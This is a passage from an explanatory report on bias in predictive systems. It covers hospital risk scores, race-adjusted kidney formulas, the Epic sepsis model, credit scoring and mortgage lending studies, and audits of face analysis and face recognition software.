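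The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

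### What the hospital's records left out

The study was persuasive largely because the researchers had access to the data they needed. People who test a commercial system from outside can usually see only its output and have to guess what caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score, the data that went into it, the outcome it was trained to predict (the label) and the patients' medical records, so they could trace the gap to the label and check their explanation by changing it.

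The researchers did not follow the patients whom the score passed over to see whether their health got worse. They measured health in the same year that the score covered, so the study shows that patients lost places in the programme but not whether their health later suffered. The paper says that differences in blood pressure and blood sugar as large as those between Black and white patients imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 percent. Those figures come from other studies of how such readings relate to survival, and the researchers did not count deaths caused by the score.

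The study also adopts the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. If some patients are too ill for a nurse's phone calls to help, ranking people by illness would also give some of the programme's places to patients who wouldn't benefit. To find out, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

### Race as an input to kidney formulas

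The cost score disadvantaged Black patients even though it left race out. The standard formulas for kidney function, which included race, also disadvantaged them for two decades. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function. In the United States, a patient with an eGFR of 20 or less can start building up waiting time for a transplant.

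Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the history of the adjustment in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. An equation published in 1999 raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21 percent, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16 percent. A white patient whose blood test gives an unadjusted eGFR of 18 qualifies for the waiting list. For a Black patient with the same result, the 1999 equation raises the figure to about 22, so she has to wait until her unadjusted eGFR falls to about 16.5.

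Specialists disagreed about removing the adjustment. Some saw removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, while others thought it had been unscientific to reduce ancestry and social circumstances to a yes-or-no question about race. In 2021 a task force from the two main US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to search old records and credit Black patients on the waiting list with the time they had lost.

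The *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, which Li (2024) wrote for the network, compares the two years before the ban with the two years after it. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black patients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 percent. Black patients' chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year of joining the waiting list rose from 23.7 to 26.9 percent. But the chance for Asian patients rose just as much, from 18.0 to 21.3 percent, even though the old formula had never adjusted their results. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group. Clearly, something besides the ban was changing as well.

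Better evidence comes from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who looked for a sudden change when the credit policy began. HealthDay (2026) reports that they analysed 181,314 transplant candidates. The transplant rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then gradually declined at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to others. The study had no randomised comparison group, but to produce the same result, an unrelated trend would have had to affect only Black patients and start when the policy did.

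By June 2025, hospitals had given credit to 21,119 people, with a median gain of 1.7 years. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of them had received a kidney. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit, partly because of missing records. At the Chicago transplant centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 potentially eligible Black patients received credit, and the centre could find no suitable old test results for another 104. Some patients first learn that they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier tests to submit. The remedy, like the cost score, therefore tended to miss people who had received little care.

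### The Epic sepsis model

A clinical tool can also fail by being inaccurate for patients in general. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

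Researchers usually measure such a model's accuracy by how often it scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version whose results ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for these results. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she may learn little from an alert that relies on the order. Another possible reason is that the first version's developers did not use a clinical definition of sepsis to label cases.

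In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the systems, they set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ranking | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

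The second version was better at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second version worked better or worse for any race or sex after they adjusted for how common sepsis was in each group. An audit limited to fairness would have missed the main problem, the number of false alarms. They did not measure whether either version changed how many patients died.

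Even here, the results depend on the label. There is no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify cases from records of symptoms, tests and treatment. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, for more than five months without showing the scores to staff. Using three standard definitions, they counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same 198,494 visits. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Under the definition used to train the model, accuracy was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis.

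Keeping the scores hidden also avoided a problem Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their study. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, the alert could help create the case it appeared to predict. Sepsis rates at their four sites did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests this effect was small.

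In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version and 95 were using version 2, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report.

### How common these design choices remain

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race adjustments. Even for kidney function, where the change has been settled policy since 2021, health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

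Questionable outcome measures appear to be much more common than race adjustments. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and rules on MDCalc, a website where doctors look up clinical calculators. Thirteen used race or ethnicity as an input, while 177, or 26 percent, defined their outcome in a way that depended on following patients after their first visit. Of those 177, 70 required at least some follow-up by phone or in person.

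Incomplete follow-up can distort a label much as cost can. A patient who can't afford another trip to the clinic, or who changes phone numbers, may have the outcome without anyone recording it. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide whether a patient with a head injury needs a scan, excluded patients they couldn't reach afterwards from their analysis.

Obra and colleagues, including Obermeyer, describe these features as potential sources of bias. They did not test whether any of the 690 tools worked worse for a particular group, and they note that a race adjustment can sometimes correct for poorer data about one group. Their survey covers only tools listed on MDCalc as of March 2023, so it can't show how many commercial care management scores still predict cost.

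## Loan records: credit scores, thin files and automated underwriting

Credit scores predict roughly what lenders want to know, whether a borrower will fall behind on payments, but less accurately for some groups than for others. This differs from the flaw in the hospital cost score, which was good at predicting the wrong outcome. Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated in *How Costly is Noise?* that unequal accuracy causes about half of the gap in US mortgage approvals between minority applicants and everyone else. Economists disagree about what causes the rest, and about whether an applicant's debts, savings and missed payments result from past exclusion.

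### How a score enters a lending decision

Credit bureaus keep files on people's loans and payments, and scoring formulas turn each file into a number. VantageScore, a joint product of the three main US bureaus, ranks people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The formula can't use race, age, income or location (Horwich, *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, 2026). Landlords and some employers also screen people by credit score, according to *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026).

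Mortgage lenders combine the credit score with other numbers, mainly the share of the applicant's income that goes to debt payments and the loan's size relative to the home's value. In 2018 and 2019, the two largest government-sponsored buyers of US mortgages required a score of at least 620. Lenders were also much more likely to turn down applicants whose debt payments exceeded half their income, as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) show in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*. Many applications also go through an *automated underwriting system*, software that checks whether a loan meets the standards of the government-backed bodies that buy or insure mortgages.

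A person with few accounts or a short credit history has a *thin file*. An immigrant may have paid her bills on time for 20 years abroad and still start with a blank file, because US bureaus generally can't see foreign records. A single lapse also counts for more in a thin file. Suppose two people each missed a payment four years ago. One has 15 accounts and has since made about 700 payments on time, so the missed payment looks like a slip. The other has one credit card and has made only 48 payments on time since. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Laura Blattner points out that one old default may be weak evidence of what someone with a thin file will do next.

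Blattner and Nelson measured how much less accurate credit scores are for mortgage applicants with thin files. In pairs of applicants where one later defaulted and the other didn't, VantageScore rated the defaulter as riskier 72 percent of the time when both had only one or two accounts, and 85 percent of the time when both had 10 to 14.

### How much less accurate the scores were

Blattner and Nelson linked anonymised credit files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to property deeds, lender records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and put all minorities in one group. They counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income. Credit files don't record rejections, so they assumed a rejection whenever a mortgage lender had checked someone's file and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This rule also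 counts people who changed their minds about buying a home as rejected.

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with jailed defendants. But 91 percent of rejected applicants had other credit, such as a card or a car loan. Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on one of those debts within two years of applying.

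The researchers checked this substitute, falling 90 days behind on another debt, on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Of those who fell behind on another debt, 42 percent also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with about 4 percent of everyone else. The substitute is clearly related to falling behind on a mortgage, but it missed about two thirds of the people who did.

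By this measure, VantageScore correctly ranked 86 percent of pairs of non-minority applicants and 81 percent of pairs of minority applicants. The figures were 87 percent for higher-income applicants and 79 percent for low-income ones.

The scoring formula itself might be at fault, since its developers fitted it to a population made up mostly of non-minority borrowers. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on 219 items from the credit files of 364,979 applicants. The accuracy gap between minority and other applicants was 4.7 points with one machine-learning model for everybody and 4.8 points with a separate model for each group.

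The contents of the files mattered much more. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on record. Both make a score less accurate. Such differences accounted for 46 percent of the accuracy gap by minority status and 53 percent of the gap by income. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of these people have less stable incomes, so their first default would be hard to predict even from an ideal file.

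### Why a noisy score hurts safe borrowers

A credit score can be right on average and still cause harm. Suppose 1,000 applicants have thick files and 1,000 have thin ones. In each group, half the applicants are safe, with a 2 percent chance of default, and half are risky, with a 20 percent chance. The score rates each applicant either high or low, and it is correct for 90 percent of those with thick files and 70 percent of those with thin ones.

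| File and score | Safe applicants | Risky applicants | Expected default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, high score | 450 | 50 | 3.8% |
| Thick, low score | 50 | 450 | 18.2% |
| Thin, high score | 350 | 150 | 7.4% |
| Thin, low score | 150 | 350 | 14.6% |

The lender knows the default rates of high and low scorers in both groups, and can afford to lend wherever the rate is 8 percent or less. It approves the high scorers, 500 people from each group, so a regulator who compared only approval rates would see no difference. But it turns away 50 safe applicants with thick files and 150 with thin ones.

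If the lender can accept a risk of only 6 percent, it still approves 500 people with thick files but nobody with a thin file, although half of the thin-file applicants are safe. At a limit of 15 percent, it approves everyone with a thin file, including all 500 risky applicants. A noisy score makes everybody look more like the average applicant, whose risk here is 11 percent, so it hurts safe borrowers when lenders are strict and helps risky ones when lenders are lenient.

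To estimate the effect in the real mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that weighs an applicant's score against everything else it knows. For this they needed the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators periodically examine whether banks are meeting the credit needs of their local communities. Banks approve more loans in eligible neighbourhoods shortly before an examination, so Blattner and Nelson used defaults on those extra loans to estimate the rate.

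The model implied that the typical error in a credit score (its standard deviation) was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The researchers then simulated what would happen if minority and low-income applicants had scores as precise as everyone else's. A "mistaken" decision in the table is one the lender would have made differently if it had known the applicant's true risk.

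| | Minority, as estimated | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, as estimated | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap in approval rates | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Mistaken rejections | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistaken approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Equal precision would cut the approval gap for minority applicants by nearly half and the gap in mistaken rejections from 6.5 to 3.3 points. For low-income applicants, the approval gap would barely change, partly because better scores would expose risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving. Blattner and Nelson advise more caution about the low-income estimates because the examinations shifted lending to that group less clearly. All the estimates depend on the assumption that risk and error follow bell curves.

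### Who gains from a more accurate model

A better model changes who gets credit even if the lender's rules stay the same. Suppose an old formula gives two borrowers each a 6 percent chance of default, and a new one puts them at 3 and 9 percent. The first borrower gets a cheaper loan, while the second pays more or is refused. If borrowers like the second are more common in one group, the gap between groups widens.

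Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning, in Goldsmith-Pinkham's summary. According to the paper, more accurate prediction would probably raise approvals in every group but could raise average loan prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers estimated these effects from past loans and did not observe lenders making the switch.

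"Predictably Unequal?" distinguishes two ways in which a more powerful model could have unequal effects. The model might pick up real relationships that a simpler formula misses, for instance that a large debt is a bad sign in someone with no savings but harmless in someone with plenty. Or it might infer a borrower's race from other information and use that. Only the second would get around the ban on using race. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that a model working with ordinary credit files would gain little from inferring race. Their separate models for minority and other applicants relied on similar variables in similar ways and were no more accurate than the shared one.

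### Whether lenders treat similar applicants alike

A lender can charge some customers more even when their credit scores are accurate. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for this in mortgages that government-backed bodies guarantee or insure. These bodies cover the losses if a borrower defaults, so the lender has little reason to charge a riskier borrower more than the bodies require.

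Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In a 2019 working version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 mortgage.

Online lenders had only somewhat smaller price gaps between groups than lenders who deal with customers in person. The gaps were about the same on loans backed by government-sponsored companies. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), online lenders' gaps were smaller in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019. Software can charge one group more without anyone meeting the borrower, for instance by raising prices where people compare fewer offers.

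The two kinds of lender differed more in whom they approved. The 2019 version estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe a dispute over the pricing result. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower interest rate. Bhutta and Hizmo argued in 2021 that groups differ in how often they do this, which could explain the apparent gap on FHA loans. Zhang and Willen countered that lenders also offer different groups different combinations of fees and rates.

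On approvals, the main challenge comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025). The study used confidential application records, which have included credit scores and debts since 2018. Bartlett and colleagues had to take such information from other data sets. Minority applicants tended to have lower scores and to borrow more relative to their means. These recorded risk factors explained most of the gaps in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. With a gap of 2 points, a lender that denied 10 of every 100 white applicants would deny 12 of every 100 minority applicants with the same recorded risk.

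Bhutta and colleagues think even this remaining gap is partly due to factors other than discrimination. Automated underwriting systems aren't given an applicant's race, so if they reject minority applicants more often than white applicants who look the same in the researchers' data, they must be using risk factors missing from that data. The 2024 version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* concludes that unequal treatment has mattered less in recent years than earlier research suggested.

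Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at a US bank regulator, examined nearly all US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 and found similar gaps in denials, but they doubt that unseen risk factors explain them. They calculated that if the records left out a factor as closely tied to race and to lenders' decisions as the credit score is, it could explain some of the gap in prices but not the gap in denials. They did not test for discrimination, and they regard the remainder only as an upper limit on how much there could be across the whole market.

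If banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard, minority borrowers who barely qualified should default less often than other borrowers who barely qualified. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the estimated default rate was 6.9 percent for these minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for the others. This gives no sign of a stricter standard, although both estimates have wide margins of error.

### Where the risk factors come from

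Bhutta and colleagues adjust for credit scores, which treats a low score as a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. Their analysis therefore counts a denial that follows from a low score as explained, even if the score is low because banks turned away the applicant's parents or because it measures her reliability poorly. A lender can treat applicants with the same score identically even when an older injustice determines who has that score.

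Blattner and Nelson describe how exclusion from credit could sustain itself. Someone who can't get a mortgage doesn't build the payment record that would make her next score more accurate, so lenders again have trouble judging her application. Differences in wealth may also sustain exclusion. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that even Black applicants with high credit scores needed to borrow a larger share of the home's price than other applicants, which they think may reflect the racial wealth gap.

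In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data to examine the origins of racial gaps in credit scores. In 2020 the average VantageScore was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. The gap between Black and white people was already 95 points at age 25 and was 92 points at age 60.

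The researchers found that missed payments were the main cause of the score gap. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt in the previous four years, compared with 36 percent of white people. The debt was most often an unpaid phone, television, gas or electricity bill. Exclusion from borrowing doesn't fully explain the gap, because about 91 percent of people had a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, and young adults in different groups opened accounts at similar rates.

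Lower incomes account for only about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap in missed payments between the two groups. Black adults ranked about 16 percentage points lower in the income distribution, and each point of rank was associated with a 0.35-point difference in the rate of missed payments. Even with detailed measures of income and wealth, Bakker and colleagues could explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps by race, class and hometown. Similar gaps appeared among people who consistently earned more than $300,000 a year.

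Childhood mattered more. Among children whose families moved, those who lived longer in places where people paid on time were more likely to pay on time as adults. This effect accounted for at least half of the differences between hometowns, and adult income explained no more than a tenth of that effect. Parents' credit scores also predicted about a third of the gaps by race, class and hometown.

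The risk factors come partly from circumstances the borrower didn't choose, but that doesn't establish that past exclusion by lenders produced them. Bakker and colleagues suggest that children may absorb local habits around money. They also cite research on how the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded for formerly enslaved people, affected financial behaviour for generations. They call the cultural explanation suggestive.

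Credit scores can overstate Black borrowers' reliability relative to white borrowers' by one measure and understate it by another. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people and 47 percent of white people fell seriously behind on payments within four years. Yet Horwich reports that 25-year-old Black consumers with spotless records both before and after the score scored over 30 points lower on average than white consumers with equally spotless records. As in the COMPAS dispute, both findings can be true because the underlying rates differ between the groups, in this case the rates of missed payments.

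VantageScore's own analysts, who guessed people's race from their postal areas, found no racial bias of the first kind. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with that method, but the difference reappeared when they used each individual's recorded race. Studies that infer race from names and addresses may similarly blur differences between groups.

### Fairer models and better data

A lender that wants a less discriminatory model first has to define discrimination. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from an online US platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. They reasoned that if the platform priced risk correctly, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. By that test, the platform had undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their actual risk. Loans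 to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, while loans to women returned 9.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for men.

The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. Overall accuracy, measured as the share of pairs of borrowers ranked correctly, rose only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent, but approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. US law forbids lenders to use a model that includes race or gender.

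Whether the corrected model is less discriminatory depends on the standard, because it treats people of equal risk more equally but approves fewer Black applicants. The profit test also covers only loans that the platform made, so it would not detect discrimination by a lender that rejected creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced its remaining loans fairly.

Changing the training data is easy but achieves little. When Blattner and Nelson gave minority and other applicants equal weight in training, their best model's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points for either group, and the gap between the groups shrank by the same amount.

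Lenders could instead change the lending threshold. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, used machine learning and credit bureau data to study separate thresholds for lower-income areas. Fairness measures often have a cost, they note, but more accurate models may help offset it. Suppose a better model cuts a lender's yearly defaults from 500 to 450 on the same number of loans. The lender could then relax its threshold in poorer areas until defaults returned to 500, and be no worse off. This would not help poor applicants who live in richer areas.

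If thin files are the main problem, adding information should help more than changing the formula. KeAi's *Integrating Credit and Debit Data for Enhanced Insights into Borrowing Behavior* (2025) describes a study in which three Norwegian researchers predicted missed credit card payments substantially better after adding customers' debit transactions. These customers already had credit cards, so the result may not carry over to people with no credit history. Extra data can also improve a model without narrowing the gap in accuracy between groups. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, the gap remained just as large.

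Blattner suggests that lenders experiment by approving some people with relatively low scores to see who repays, as some online lenders already do. If a bank made small loans to 1,000 such people and 150 defaulted, it would lose money on the defaults but gain repayment data that no existing file contains. The other 850 borrowers would have a repayment record to show the next lender.

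## Tests by outsiders: error rates by group and matched trials on live platforms

The hospital and mortgage studies relied on records that companies and agencies rarely release. Outsiders can test a system without such records if they can use it. They can give it cases whose correct answers they already know and compare its error rates across groups. They can also change a single detail, such as a name or a picture, and see whether the system responds differently.

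### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photo. They ran the tests in spring 2017. Existing test sets included few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4 percent of the people in one US government set, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three darkest types "darker". They determined each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. The table shows the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

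| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Checking Microsoft's product by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 10.7 percent for women, about half the rate for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the sample but 61 to 72 percent of the errors across the three products.

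Photo quality could have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where portrait quality was consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 24 percent of the darker-skinned women there and none of the other members.

Skin colour itself may not have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later study by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type had a minimal effect on these products' decisions.

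Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Overall error at the three named companies had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Their error on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 points within seven months, according to a summary of the results. Amazon's product mislabelled 31 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 percent.

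This suggests that bad publicity prompted the improvements, although the two sets of companies may have differed in other ways. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the researchers used. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft improved by balancing its training data. Companies whose gender classifiers had not been publicly audited continued to lag. *Saving Face* (2020) reports notably larger gaps at Clarifai, one such company, than at its competitors.

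These scores are now out of date because IBM stopped selling general-purpose face analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender feature.

### Official tests of face recognition

*Gender Shades* tested software that labels the person in a single photo as male or female. It did not test face recognition, although people often cite it as evidence that face recognition fails Black women. Face recognition software compares photos by turning each one into a list of numbers, calculating how similar the lists are, and reporting a match if the similarity passes a threshold. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

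The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers choose to submit. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos from police, visa, immigration and border records. Only the police photos came with the person's race, so for the others they used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

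False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the higher-quality photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. A few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false positives.

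Most academic studies had missed the larger disparity because of how they set the threshold. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, but researchers often adjusted it for each group until the false positive rates were equal, then compared false negatives. This hides any difference in false positives.

A false positive harms different people depending on how people use the system. If a phone mistakes a stranger for its owner, the stranger gets into the owner's phone. Staff may wrongly accuse a customer if a shop's camera mistakes that customer for a known thief. People in a group with a high false positive rate therefore have less secure phones and a higher risk of false accusation.

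On good frontal photos, the error rate in NIST's tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Gaps in false positives remain. In March 2025, the top algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Those are the extremes, and ratios between such narrow groups are noisy. On average across the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

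More recent results look similar. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Poland and 1 in 1,550 from Ghana. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the September update had new leaders in accuracy but that demographic disparities persisted.

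As accuracy improves, the absolute gap between groups' error rates narrows, but the ratio may stay the same. If one group's error rate falls from 10 to 1 in 10,000 and another's from 100 to 10, the gap shrinks from 90 to 9 in 10,000, but the second group's rate is still ten times the first's. The remaining difference may be too small to matter for unlocking phones. The Federation's report argues that it still matters for police work, where poor photos make errors much more common.

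The same report tracked the ratios for eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other four companies had mixed records. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how some of them narrowed the gaps.

The ratios may partly reflect the test photos. Cameras and lighting differ between countries, and some records have the wrong name. If one woman appears in the files under two names, a correct match between her photos counts as a false positive. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups.

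### From test photos to police searches

When an algorithm searches a database, each person in it is another chance for a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example in which one algorithm returned false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group, the East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of one, so the algorithm itself accounts for a roughly 60-fold difference.

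West African women had about 19 times as many false matches as Eastern European women, even though the database held only 11,000 West African women. With equal numbers in the database, they would have had about 50 times as many. These are rough estimates, because some algorithms don't search by comparing one pair at a time. With another algorithm in the same document, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the disparity depends heavily on which product a buyer chooses.

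Photos in real use are often much worse than the ones NIST tests with. In March 2026, the best algorithm for matching mugshots missed about 1 match in 500, but it missed about 1 in 30 when matching kiosk photos against visa photos. Bad photos can cause false positives as well as these false negatives. Grother showed that two different people can get a high similarity score when the image is only 32 by 24 pixels. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with known identities and demographic details, so the size of the gaps between groups in surveillance use is uncertain.

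Results also depend on the confidence threshold for a match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to compare photos of members of Congress with a set of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent, while its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. It added that the mugshots might have skewed the result, because if they included many people of colour, members of Congress who were people of colour had more chances to match. The ACLU answered that an inaccurate default setting was dangerous in itself.

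British police had a similar problem with their own system. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) introduces an independent test, run by the National Physical Laboratory, of the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In 10,000 searches per group for people who aren't in the database, those rates would produce false matches for 4 white people, 400 Asian people and 550 Black people.

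Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also produces fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known about the bias for more than a year. They had successfully opposed a measure to address it after complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

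Investigators sometimes set no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. The software then returns 50 faces whether or not the right person is in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false positive rates are then irrelevant, and the result depends on how well a person picks from the list. People also tend to be worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches have therefore involved police mistakes as well as software errors.

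### Speech and skin

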